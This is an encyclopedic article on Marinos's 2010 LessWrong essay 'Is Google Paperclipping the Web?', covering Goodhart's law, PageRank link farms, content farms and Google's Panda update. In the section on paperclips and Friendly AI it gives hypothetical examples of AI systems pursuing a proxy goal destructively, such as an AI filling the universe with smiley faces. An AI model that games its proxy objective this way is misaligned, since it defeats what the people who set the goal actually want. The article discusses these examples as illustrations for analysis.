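# "Is Google Paperclipping the Web?" and optimization by proxy in social systems

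## The 2010 post, its author and the ideas behind it

"Is Google Paperclipping the Web? The Perils of Optimization by Proxy in Social Systems" is an essay by Alexandros Marinos, published on 10 May 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Marinos argued that a search engine cannot measure a web page's quality directly, so it ranks pages by a measurable feature that good pages usually have, such as links from other sites. Once a high rank is worth money, site owners produce that feature without the quality, and the web fills with pages built to rank well. He saw this as a small, real case of a danger that writers on AI had mostly illustrated with thought experiments.

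Marinos called the pattern optimization by proxy. A selector wants a target quality it cannot measure directly, such as the usefulness of a page, so it uses a measurable property, the proxy, instead. An employer does this when sorting job applicants by the name of their university, as does a search engine when sorting pages by PageRank, Google's original score, which depends on the links pointing to a page. Neither is necessarily a mistake, because a proxy is often the only practical way to choose among a very large number of candidates. Marinos named Google as one of the technology companies he most respected and did not object to the early results.

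### The author

The byline reads only "Alexandros", but his disclaimer and comments identify him as Alexandros Marinos. The disclaimer, at the foot of the essay, names Professor Paul Krause as his PhD supervisor and says that Krause essentially wrote the section that treats ranking as a problem in probability. In the comments, Alexandros mentioned his experience with complex distributed systems and linked to an example, Marinos and Briscoe (2009), *Community Cloud Computing*. Alexandros Marinos was in the computing department at the University of Surrey, and Gerard Briscoe worked at the London School of Economics. *Digital Ecosystems in the Clouds* (2009), an earlier paper on the same proposal, thanks Paul Krause of Surrey for helpful discussions, which connects Marinos to the supervisor named in the disclaimer. Crediting the essay to Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, is a mistake.

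In the cloud paper, Marinos and Briscoe wanted to replace the data centres of companies such as Google and Amazon with the spare capacity of ordinary people's computers. The owners would have their own interests, and the two thought central control of the machines impractical. They gave the example of game consoles. Manufacturers try to restrict what owners can do with their consoles, owners and hackers break the restrictions, and the manufacturers routinely lose the arms race that follows. The 2010 essay describes a similar situation, in which one powerful party sets a rule and many self-interested people find ways around it.

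Marinos wrote in the essay's disclaimer that he had published large parts of it at the Web Science 2010 conference, and in a comment he described it as a heavily modified version of an academic paper. The conference met in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 26 and 27 April, two weeks before the essay went up on LessWrong. WebSci10's *Conference Program* (2010) lists neither Marinos nor Krause among the speakers, which suggests that they presented a poster. A poster would still have come with a paper, since WebSci10's *Author Information* (2010) asked for a full text of four to eight pages by 26 March for every accepted talk or poster.

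Marinos then kept revising the LessWrong version. He added a summary after a reader complained that long posts without one were not worth starting. He also changed his explanation of why proxies are used, which at first was mainly that computing power is scarce. A commenter objected that computing power is cheap compared with human labour, and that the real obstacle is that nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a good page. Marinos agreed that the second problem was harder and promised a revision. The text now says that a selector turns to a proxy when processing power is limited or when it cannot define its goal.

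### Older names for the same trouble

Economists and social scientists had described something very close to this in the 1970s. The best-known version is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original version, in which a statistical regularity that people have observed "will tend to collapse" once they put pressure on it in order to control something. For example, a central bank might notice a steady relation between interest rates and the growth of one measure of money, and start using it to set policy. Banks and borrowers then move their business into forms that the measure does not count, and the relation disappears. The version most people now quote, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase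 by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart's original is broader than the paraphrase, and vaguer because it gives no reason for the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that later writers have applied the law well beyond his wording, and that several distinct kinds of failure now share the name. Marinos's essay is mostly about one of them, in which people who do not share the selector's aim control part of the data the selector chooses from.

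Two ideas related to the law also appear at the start of the essay. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it was meant to monitor. The Lucas critique, from the economist Robert Lucas, holds that a relationship estimated from past data is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Campbell's law is the closest to Marinos's complaint about the web, since it covers damage to the activity as well as to the measurement.

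Marinos added that line of links after publication, when commenters had told him about the earlier work, so it is not a list of the essay's sources.

### The G and G* account

One of those links leads to a post on LessWrong itself, *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, which a user called blogospheroid published in March 2010. The post briefly introduces the law and proposes roughly the following explanation of how it comes to operate. Superiors want some goal, G, which they have not defined. They replace it with a simpler, more explicit target, G*, which has so far correlated with G in ordinary practice, and they give G* to their subordinates. A few well-meaning subordinates see what the superiors want and propose a better target, but most people simply pursue G*, and over time they try every available means of reaching it.

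Because G* is simpler than G, a person or organisation that pursues only G* has a competitive advantage over one that tries to serve both. The decay can therefore happen without everyone turning cynical, as long as those who do are rewarded and the rest fall behind. The probability that someone who delivers G* has also delivered G, which blogospheroid wrote as P(G|G*), declines until the two are unrelated. The post illustrates this with the old story of the Soviet nail factories, which made large numbers of tiny, useless nails when their targets were set by number, and a few giant ones when the targets were set by weight.

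A commenter there pointed out a flaw in the first step. If G were truly undefined, the superiors would not care what happened, but they plainly do. The commenter suggested that G may instead be hard to put into words, hard to measure, or hard to commit to. The commitment problem arises when, for example, a police chief knows exactly what a safe neighbourhood is and sincerely means to reward the officers who produce one, but the officers cannot check that the chief won't quietly reward drug-bust revenue instead. Paying by hours worked and complaints lodged is cruder but more credible, because everybody can verify it. Google faces the other two problems, since page quality is hard to measure at the scale of the web and hard to put into words precisely enough for a program.

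Marinos reached his version separately. When a reader recommended blogospheroid's post to him, he replied that he had searched for earlier formulations of the concept and found none, because keyword search could not find this sort of thing. The dates are consistent with his account. The essay went up at 13:25 UTC on 10 May, and a comment linking to blogospheroid's post appeared under it at 16:17. In *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, a follow-up from later that month, Marinos wrote that he had laboured over the first essay for at least a year and a half, which means he began it in 2008, well before March 2010. The evidence is mostly his own word, but he had little reason to invent it, and he linked prominently to the earlier post as soon as he knew of it.

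The two accounts overlap a good deal but differ in who does the faking. In blogospheroid's, someone sets a target for subordinates, who obey it too literally. In Marinos's, the site owners do not work for Google. Nobody assigned them a number of links to collect, and many would have linked to one another's pages even if search engines had never existed. They begin to manufacture links when they learn that links affect rank. Marinos's version therefore covers cases in which the selector never intended to set a target, but only treated other people's behaviour as evidence and let this be known.

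### Paperclips and Friendly AI

The verb "paperclipping" in the title comes from the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that is far more capable than any human and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example in 2003, and by 2010 it was common shorthand on LessWrong. The machine turns factories, and eventually cities and their inhabitants, into paperclips, not out of malice but because they all contain usable matter and its goal gives it no reason to spare them. Making the machine more intelligent does not help, because it would use the added intelligence to make paperclips.

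Readers of the essay also needed to know the term "Friendly AI", which LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave to the positive side of the same problem. It meant an AI, possibly far more intelligent than humans, designed so that its goals are good for people and remain so as it rewrites and improves itself. One proposal, also Yudkowsky's, was coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI would, roughly, work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on that. In *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, blogospheroid preferred this remedy, reasoning that if somebody could define the goal G completely, nobody would need a proxy G*. The connection between Goodhart's law and AI design had therefore appeared on LessWrong two months before Marinos wrote.

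Marinos added a working example to discussions of Friendly AI, which had relied on hypothetical machines. In his conclusion he wrote that real cases, "albeit in scale, are all around us". Google's ranking algorithm was less intelligent than a person, and experts at the company constantly supervised and corrected it. In his view, it was still pushing the web in a direction that hardly anyone involved wanted, except the manipulators.

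Some readers doubted that "paperclipping" was the right word for this. One proposed "tiling the web with smiley faces" instead. The phrase comes from another stock example, in which an AI built to make people happy learns to recognise happiness by smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. This example fits better because a smile is a proxy for happiness, and the AI fails in the way that Marinos accused PageRank of failing. The paperclip maximizer just has a worthless goal, since paperclips aren't a proxy for anything. A user called Clippy, who wrote in character as a paperclip maximizer, commented that Google had obviously not turned the web into paperclips and wondered why anyone would ask.

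### Reception

The essay reached LessWrong's front page and drew 105 comments, several from people who knew the industry. One commenter who worked in search engine optimization (SEO), the trade of changing sites so that they rank higher, said the essay largely matched their existing view, though seeing Google as the side with less computing power was new to them. A Google employee, who did not work on search, said the company was keen to keep records of what users do because people trying to manipulate the rankings do not control those records, which makes them a cleaner check on the results. Another commenter, blogospheroid, suggested a tournament with alternating prizes for the best ranking algorithm and for the best spam that could fool it.

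Somebody submitted the essay to Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, under a different title. Marinos remarked in the comments that the title "did most of the work" and was not the one he would have picked. It was very probably "sufficiently advanced spam is indistinguishable from content", a line from the essay that plays on Arthur C. Clarke's remark about technology and magic. SEO Book's *Why 'Spam' is Everywhere & Why That Means Nothing!*, a trade-blog post that seems from the news it mentions to date from about August 2010, reports that a Google engineer submitted a piece to Hacker News under that title. If that was the essay, its widest audience saw it presented as an argument about spam, under a headline that didn't mention AI.

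The follow-up on possible remedies appeared on 27 May 2010 and attracted less interest. A commenter there announced a new LessWrong wiki page, titled "Goodhart's law", for the idea behind both posts. On 29 December 2010 a commenter on another post listed the site's treatments of the subject with their scores at the time. Marinos's essay had 32 points and the follow-up had 11, while a post called "Self-fulfilling correlations" had 77. The commenter suspected that many people work out the idea themselves before learning its older names, and recalled a college discussion group that had called it the "optimized signifier", with grades as the signifier of learning.

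The scores later rose to 56 and 24. The record is still very small: two posts, a comment thread, one submission to Hacker News, a passing reference on a trade blog and a line in someone's list. None of it shows that the essay influenced later AI research. Its resemblance to that research isn't evidence of influence either, because people have often arrived at the idea independently. On LessWrong, the older name, "Goodhart's law", prevailed over "optimization by proxy". About sixty later posts and comments, the most recent from May 2022, link to *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, including two posts by Marinos.

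## How rewarding a proxy destroys its value as evidence

Marinos began with newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at a parent's beak to be fed. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, to find out what they responded to. The most effective model hardly resembled a gull. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes it as a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which chicks pecked at faster than at a real beak. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus.

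It is still unclear why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and his co-author Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the red spot on its parent's bill from below, which makes the spot look longer. Ross-Smith found little support for this in experiments on a related species. The experiments gave some support to the idea that the rod resembles food, such as a worm, but could not rule out that the chick's response is an accident of its nervous system.

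Marinos needed only the point that the chick has no concept of a mother and follows a simple rule that usually finds one. A striped stick easily fools the chick, but the rule works in nature because the parent wants the chick fed as much as the chick does, and nobody gains by faking a beak.

Other birds do face fakers, such as the cuckoo chicks in their nests. Begging is usually a reliable sign of how hungry a nestling is, because it uses energy, can attract predators and takes food from siblings. A cuckoo chick is unrelated to any other nestlings in the nest, so it loses less by exaggerating. According to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, one cuckoo chick's calls stimulate reed warblers as much as the calls of a whole brood of their own.

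### PageRank and the link farm

Google's founders explained PageRank by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random, sometimes gets bored, and then starts again on a page chosen at random. A page's score is the probability of finding the surfer there. In the notation of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, the score p of a page j is

p(j) = (1 − c)/N + c × (the sum of p(i)/out(i) over all pages i that link to j)

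Here N is the number of pages on the web and out(i) is the number of links on page i. The damping factor c, typically 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. A link is therefore worth more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/N.

Early links were good evidence of a page's quality because people usually made them to send readers to something worth reading, not to raise a page's search ranking. But the evidence was never perfect. Jones points out in *Creating Networks Through Search* that PageRank counts a link as a vote whether the linking page praises or attacks its target, and that people tend to link to pages that already have many links, so part of a page's score can come from an early start. Jones also notes that Google's founders considered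 deliberate manipulation but thought the cost of buying links would largely prevent it.

A link farm avoids that cost, since its owner creates the linking pages. Suppose that k pages link only to one target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to any of them. Write t for the target's score and b for the score of each of the other pages. The formula gives

b = (1 − c)/N + ct/k

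t = (1 − c)/N + ckb

Putting the first equation into the second gives t = (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N + c²t, and so

t = (1 − c)(ck + 1) / (N(1 − c²)) = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target scores 851/1.85 = 460 times the average page, even though no reader has recommended it.

The result agrees with the first theorem in Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, which has an extra term for any links the spammer gets from outside. They also prove (in their second theorem) that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López analyzed a simpler farm, in which the k pages link to the target but it doesn't link back (AIRWeb, *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, 2005). Their formula gives the target about 128 times the average score for the same 1,000 pages. Linking back multiplies this by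 3.6, because the surfer keeps returning to the target.

The farm redistributes score among its pages without increasing their total. Adding t to the k copies of b gives (k + 1)/N, exactly what 1,001 average pages would have. This works because the first term of the formula gives every page a small minimum score, even if nobody links to it. The farm collects a thousand of these minimums and concentrates nearly half of its total score on one page. Spammers can also cooperate by linking their targets to each other and dropping the targets' links back to the other pages. With two farms of 1,000 pages each, the formula in Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina gives each target 851 times the average score.

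People did use the technique. Baeza-Yates and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 million pages by Eiron and colleagues, in which 11 of the 20 addresses with the highest PageRank were pornographic. All 11 had got there by concentrating the minimum scores of many pages. Search engines combined PageRank with other signals, so those pages would not necessarily have topped the search results.

The same workshop paper shows that low-ranked pages gain the most from colluding. The researchers built an artificial web of roughly 106,000 pages, picked groups of up to 100 pages at different levels of PageRank, and linked every page in a group to every other. All the pages in the lowest group rose into the top tenth of the ranking, while groups that already had high scores gained little. Because manipulation helps pages that nobody recommends much more than pages that many people recommend, it makes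 a high score less informative.

### What a high score is worth

In Krause's section of the essay, quality causes links, because a good page attracts attention from people who then link to it. A search engine has to infer quality from links. To do this with Bayes' rule, it needs three numbers: how often good pages score high, how often poor pages score high, and the share of all pages that are good, which is called the prior.

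An invented example shows how the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 pages are good, and that 80% of the good pages and 5% of the poor ones score high. Then 160 good pages and 40 poor ones score high, so a high scorer has an 80% chance of being good. Next, the owners of poor pages learn to build links, and 40% of poor pages score high. Finally, some writers of good pages give up, and the share of good pages halves.

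| Invented case, per 1,000 pages | Good pages scoring high | Poor pages scoring high | Chance that a high scorer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before manipulation | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Poor pages score high 40% of the time | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| The share of good pages halves as well | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| The share of good pages halves, with no faking | 80 | 45 | 64% |

In this example, faking does much more damage than the change in the prior, which Krause stressed. Faking alone lowers the chance that a high-scoring page is good from 80% to 33%, while halving the share of good pages alone lowers it only to 64%. A high score multiplies the odds that a page is good by the rate at which good pages score high divided by the rate at which poor pages do. Faking cuts this ratio from 80/5 = 16 to 80/40 = 2. If poor pages scored high as often as good ones, the ratio would be 1 and the score would carry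 no information about whether a page is good.

The prior matters more to the essay's complaint about the web itself. Better detection of fakes could bring the 40% back down towards 5% and restore most of the score's value, but it would not bring back good pages that people had stopped writing, at least until ranking well rewarded those people again.

### Why the ranker struggles to keep up

Google had to judge billions of pages and could devote few resources to each, while a page's owner could spend days on that page. Marinos concluded that Google's engineers could pursue only the common, easily recognised tricks and would knowingly leave the subtler ones alone. He acknowledged that the engineers had two advantages, the final say over the results and the element of surprise.

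A commenter added a third, the threat of punishment, arguing that most people doing serious search engine optimization have profitable sites and would be foolish to risk their whole income for a slightly higher rank. Marinos replied that they could test risky methods on throwaway sites first, then use only the reliable methods on the sites they cared about.

This assumes that a proxy which is easy to compute is also easy to fake. Marinos made an exception for NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. He wrote that current proxies were not of that kind. But the assumption is weak in more ordinary cases too. A reed warbler can hear begging without effort, and in most nests the begging is still honest because exaggeration has drawbacks for the chick. The user records that the Google employee mentioned are also easy to compute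 but harder to fake. A proxy's value as evidence depends on how difficult or harmful it is to produce without the quality, and for whom.

Marinos doubted two of the usual defences, keeping the algorithm secret and combining several proxies. Anyone can test a secret algorithm by changing a page and seeing how its rank changes, and an industry was already doing so. He dismissed combining several proxies as equivalent to using one complicated proxy. He granted that this would be harder to manipulate, but thought manipulating it would also be more profitable, since fewer people would bother.

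The point about secrecy is sound, although secrecy still forces manipulators to spend resources on experiments. The point about combining proxies is weaker. If a combined score cut the share of poor pages scoring high from 40% to 10% in the example above, the chance that a high-scoring page is good would rise from 33% to 67%. The few remaining manipulators might each earn more, but searchers would be much better off.

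Detection has a similar effect and similar limits, since it reduces what spammers gain but may not stop them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina observed that the most effective farm is also easy to recognise, because software often generates large farms and gives thousands of pages the same number of links. Spammers can use irregular farms instead, which score somewhat less but are harder to find. Another method compares a page's normal score with the score it would have if only known good pages received the minimum. On the AltaVista search engine's index of August 2003, this method identified 25,000 of 31 million sites, and about 95% of those were the targets of very large farms.

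### Spam that is nearly content

If Google kept adding checks, its proxy might come so close to real quality that the only way to game the proxy would be to write a good page. Marinos summed up this hope as "sufficiently advanced spam is indistinguishable from content". He did not expect it to come true, because a ranker with enough computing power and a good enough definition of quality to get that far could measure quality directly, without a proxy.

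Several readers liked the idea anyway. One thought that if nobody can be sure whether the people gaming a proxy are doing any harm, that is a sign of a good proxy. Another proposed a Turing test for spam, in which anything a human judge can't tell from genuine content counts as content.

Marinos answered with the example of pages built to carry advertisements, which were the business of the content farms. Such a page has to be useful enough to rank well and draw a visitor in, but not so useful that the visitor finds the answer and has no reason to click on an advert. The most profitable page for the owner is therefore a mediocre one, and a human judge might well accept it as genuine. Pressure from the ranker improves such pages only until further improvement would cost the owner more in lost clicks than it earned in extra visitors.

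A commenter, JenniferRM, suggested measuring this directly. Google ran both the search engine and the advertising system, so it could look for pages that visitors reached from a search and left through an advert within seconds. She doubted that Google had much incentive to do it. Marinos thought that spammers could evade the check by switching to another advertising company, and that it might penalise too many honest pages. Her proposal is still a good reply to the line about advanced spam, because it uses visitors' behaviour, which can differ even when the text looks fine.

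### Is any judgement free of proxies?

Alex Flint, a commenter who also doubted the comparison with AI, asked what distinguishes optimization by proxy from ordinary inference. Every search engine has to infer quality from evidence, since even a superintelligence could not observe a page's quality directly. On this view, a proxy is just evidence, and PageRank's fault was using too little of it.

Marinos replied that people looking through PageRank's results would more or less agree on which pages were false positives. PageRank's inference is therefore worse than a person's, and human judgement can serve as the standard. Flint accepted that people do better but said that they also observe and infer, just with more sophisticated methods. If so, getting rid of the proxy can only mean collecting more kinds of evidence and reasoning better from them.

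Marinos then partly conceded the point. He recalled a man who had written articles to a formula designed to please readers of Hacker News, received a good number of votes, and then revealed what he had done. Some readers felt manipulated, while others said that if they had enjoyed an article, it did not matter how he had produced it. Marinos wrote that if this was spam, humans could not detect it, and that catching it would require inferring the writer's intentions, which might be impossible.

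Flint was right that no sharp line separates a proxy from other evidence, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on one. A geologist who dates a rock by its fossils also relies on indirect evidence, but publishing the method doesn't change the fossils, whereas people do change their links when they learn that Google counts them. The useful distinction is whether interested parties can alter the evidence, and it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

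### Four kinds of failure

The examples so far do not all go wrong in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures known as Goodhart's law into four kinds, which often occur together.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If quality and luck were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a page that was a given amount above average in links would, on average, be only half as far above average in quality. This happens even when every link is honest, and no imperfect measure avoids it. In the extremal kind, selection picks cases unlike those in which the proxy was reliable. The gull chick's striped rod is an example, since it lies outside the range of real beaks.

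In the causal kind, the selector's intervention breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who builds so many windmills in a windy area that they slow the wind. A search engine could do something similar even if nobody cheats, because people find and link to the pages it ranks first, so those links partly reflect the earlier ranking.

Link farms belong to the fourth kind of failure, adversarial failure, which is caused by agents with different goals. One of its two main forms is adversarial misalignment, in which agents know how the selector chooses and use that knowledge for their own ends. The other is the cobra effect, in which the selector offers a reward and agents find an unwanted way to earn it. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The Soviet nail factories are an example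 of the cobra effect. Link farms are closer to adversarial misalignment because Google never set out to reward anyone for links, although link farm owners, like the cobra breeders, manufacture what is being counted.

### Choosing a rule that people will try to beat

A selector can try to choose a rule that allows for how manipulators will respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and alters its features to get accepted, which reduces its payoff by an amount that depends on the change. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct decisions for the original features.

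An invented example shows how Jury can win. Suppose that good pages are those with at least 100 honest links, and that a high rank is worth faking up to 50 links. If the bar is 100 links, any page with at least 50 honest links can reach it by faking the rest. If Jury raises the bar to 150, only pages with at least 100 honest links can reach it, and the decisions are correct again. This defence works even though the rule is public, but it forces a good page with 100 honest links to fake another 50.

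For arbitrary cost functions, even finding a rule close to the best possible one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. For a natural class of cost functions, Jury can come as close as it likes to the best possible result, even if it has to learn what a good page is from labelled examples, but it has to know the costs. Raising the bar fails if poor pages can fake links more easily than good ones, and a spammer whose software has already built one link farm may well be able to do so.

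*Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) changes the earlier assumptions about agents by letting their manipulations affect one another, as in search, where one page rises only if another falls. Under certain conditions on the costs of manipulation and on these side effects, the agents settle into a single equilibrium, and the selector can still learn a good rule from examples.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) drops the assumption that agents adapt at once. A selector that changes its rule more slowly than the agents adapt becomes the leader and chooses a rule with their eventual response in mind, while one that updates faster becomes the follower and keeps reacting to what they have just done. In some settings, both the selector and the agents prefer the outcome in which the agents lead.

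## What the posts predicted about web search and what happened

Marinos thought that Google could catch automated manipulation, such as link farms or sites that copied other people's text. He was more worried about cheap original pages written by people. Many of these pages' owners earned money from AdSense, Google's programme for placing adverts on other companies' sites and sharing the revenue.

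### Three proxies on one page

A "made-for-AdSense" page is full of words that people search for but has little useful content. Marinos counted at least three proxies it exploits. The search engine ranks it well because it has the features of a relevant page. The searcher sees only a title and a short snippet, takes the matching words as a sign that the page answers the question, and clicks. The advertiser chose keywords rather than sites, so it pays to appear next to text it might have avoided. The page's owner then spends the ad revenue on more such pages.

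Marinos also argued that better publishers could have earned this money. That is true only when a cheap page takes a visitor from a better one, and some cheap pages covered questions that nobody else had covered. He thought inexperienced users suffered most, because they type the most general queries and click on the most adverts, but he gave no figures.

His main example was Demand Media, the company behind the how-to site eHow. He wrote that it bought search logs from internet providers, looked for profitable phrases, and paid about $5 for an article, expecting its writers to finish five an hour. Nieman Lab notes that the company's chief executive strongly denied running a content farm, and gives a typical fee of $15 per article. According to Demand Media (2013), its own sites took in $15.14 per thousand page views in 2011, so a $15 article covered its writer's fee after about 1,000 views.

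Marinos predicted that no improvement to the algorithm would help unless Google aggressively removed such sites from its results, which it had so far been unwilling to do. Google's actions nine months later put this prediction to the test.

### Panda

On 24 February 2011 Google announced a change, later known as Panda, that lowered the ranking of sites with copied or unhelpful content but did not remove them. The following month, two senior Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told *Wired* that to build Panda they had asked outside testers questions about sample sites, such as whether they would trust the site with a credit card or give a child medicine the site recommended. The engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from the rest. Panda was therefore still a proxy for quality, but it was fitted to human judgements.

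Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), though that figure doesn't measure how much the results improved. A week earlier, Google had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Google did not use the extension's data to build Panda, but Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. This is decent evidence that Panda found sites people disliked, although it doesn't show how many good sites Panda demoted by mistake.

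In April, Google extended Panda to all searches in English and began using the blocking data in some cases, which affected a further 2% of American queries (Google, 2011). In August it extended Panda to other languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of queries (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

The first version, launched in February 2011, seems to have missed eHow, whose American audience peaked at 70.5 million visitors in March, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. The April extension better matches the later fall in eHow's audience. The search analysis firm Sistrix estimated that eHow's placement in Google's results dropped by 66% that month, a figure that Demand Media called "significantly overstated" in Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline*. The company reported smaller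 falls of 20% in visits from search engines and 12% in eHow's page views, according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011). Its shares fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*.

Then the business recovered for a while. Page views across Demand's sites rose from 8.23 billion in 2010 to 10.38 billion in 2011, and revenue reached a record $324.9 million (*Demand Media sees record revenue and page views*, 2012). Page views rose another 27% in 2012. At the end of that year, a reader could have concluded that Marinos's prediction was right.

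The larger losses came in 2013. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for that year reports several drops in visits from Google that together were larger than any before. By September eHow had 46.3 million American visitors, 34% below its peak. In the last quarter of 2015, Demand Media reported that revenue from its content business had fallen 44% in a year, mainly because of eHow's lost traffic and lower advertising rates.

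The prediction was therefore wrong as Marinos stated it. Google badly damaged the best-known content farm by changing its algorithm, without removing the site. But the damage took more than two years, and Google's rankings were not the only cause. Demand Media also changed what it published. After Google's changes, it reviewed its library and withdrew articles, writing off $5.9 million of content in 2011 and another $4.5 million over the next two years. This was a better outcome than demotion alone because it took the pages off the web.

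Google ranked Demand's pages and also paid for them, so it could have put pressure on Demand by ending the payments. The essay hardly mentions this. About 34% of Demand's revenue in 2013 came through its advertising and content agreements with Google.

Google's engineers later confirmed much of the diagnosis. During the U.S. government's antitrust case against Google, the company's lawyers and an expert witness interviewed engineers about how ranking works. In the notes published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim recalls starting a page quality team 17 years earlier, around 2008 and two years before the essay, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article. Kim describes the resulting quality score as largely a property of the site rather than the query, which gives publishers a reason to delete weak pages that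 can hurt the good ones.

### Better measures

In his follow-up, Marinos sorted the possible remedies into better measures, better incentives and human judgement. He doubted that anyone could define a quality such as relevance precisely enough to compute it. In practice, a better measure meant a more complicated proxy, which he still expected to work only for a while.

One commenter suggested multiplying several measures instead of adding them. If one page scores 10 on each of three measures and another scores 28, 1 and 1, both add up to 30, but the products are 1,000 and 28. Inflating a single measure therefore helps a manipulator much less. Google does something similar, according to the notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Its main ranking signals are weighted sums of the logarithms of simpler signals, and adding logarithms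 is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

Chronos, the Google employee, had recommended user records as another measure because publishers do not control them. Marinos asked what would stop spammers from imitating innocent users on rarely searched phrases. Chronos answered only that Google took fraud seriously and that spammers probably preferred easier methods.

The antitrust case showed how heavily Google relied on these records. In slides for a staff meeting in late 2016, later a trial exhibit, the engineer Eric Lehman wrote, "We do not understand documents. We fake it" (Lehman (2023)). Google recorded how people reacted to a page, so that each searcher benefited from the reactions of earlier ones. Lehman called this the source of Google's magic, though he described his account as "grossly simplified".

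One of the systems that stores this data is Navboost, which is in effect a very large table of queries, results and clicks. It uses 13 months of data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The court found that Google had gained part of its advantage through illegal agreements, so it ordered Google to share some of this data with competitors.

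Chronos was right about the value of the records, but too optimistic in calling them clean. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easily manipulated and a poor proxy for what helps users. Clicks are also biased even when nobody manipulates them, because people click more on whatever is at the top. An early signal based on the share of people who clicked therefore tended to confirm the existing ranking until an engineer corrected for position.

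Google also measures how long a visitor stays on a page before returning to the results. This catches pages with a good title and no useful content, but it may not catch made-for-AdSense pages, because a visitor who leaves through an advert doesn't return to the results and so can look satisfied. Marinos was also right to worry about rare phrases. Lehman admitted that the method fails on documents that are new, recently changed or rarely shown, because there are few reactions to learn from.

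### Incentives and many local judges

Better incentives would align the faker's interest with the selector's, as with the gull and its chick. Marinos mentioned company shares for employees and thought that such schemes worked only sometimes. He gave no example from search, but Nayak's account includes a good one. As people moved to phones, Google told site owners that it would rank mobile-friendly pages higher in searches from phones. Owners who redesigned their pages to gain rank also gave readers what they wanted, since the easiest way to pass a test of mobile-friendliness is to make the page work on a phone.

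One of the two forms of human judgement was a hierarchy of managers with complete discretion and no written rules to exploit. Marinos rejected this because it invites corruption and because a machine has no discretion to use. But Google already used some human discretion. In *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, Cutts defended the company's practice of acting against spam by hand, agreeing with the law professor James Grimmelmann that a search engine needs to do this to close loopholes quickly.

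Marinos preferred to spread decisions over many people, so that no single proxy would be worth attacking. On Twitter, each user decides whether to pass a story on, and a user who spreads rubbish loses followers and influence. He compared this to a population with varied immune systems, where a virus that defeats some does not defeat them all. Search was harder to spread out in this way, but he saw a start in question-and-answer services such as Stack Overflow, Yahoo! Answers and Aardvark, which sent a question to people likely to know the answer. He predicted, with some stated doubt, that news and search would both return to networks of people after a period of central control.

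This has mostly not happened in search. Google bought Aardvark before the follow-up appeared and closed it in 2011. Yahoo! Answers closed in 2021. In September 2025 the court found that Google was still dominant and that no rival had taken market share from it. It also found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots for information they once looked up with a search engine. Chatbots draw on what many people have written, but a few companies run them, and the user gets one answer instead of a choice among people with reputations.

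The forecast was more accurate about news, because people now get a lot of it from each other on social networks. But the networks soon began ranking posts by how likely users were to react to them, which put a central proxy back between the people sharing stories and the people reading them.

### Have the results become worse?

Complaints about search continued after the content farms. When Google announced another change to counter low-quality pages in August 2022, Fortune (2022) noted a series of headlines about declining results. Such complaints are weak evidence that results got worse. The existence of spam is also weak evidence, because the amount of spam on the web can grow while a search engine shows less of it.

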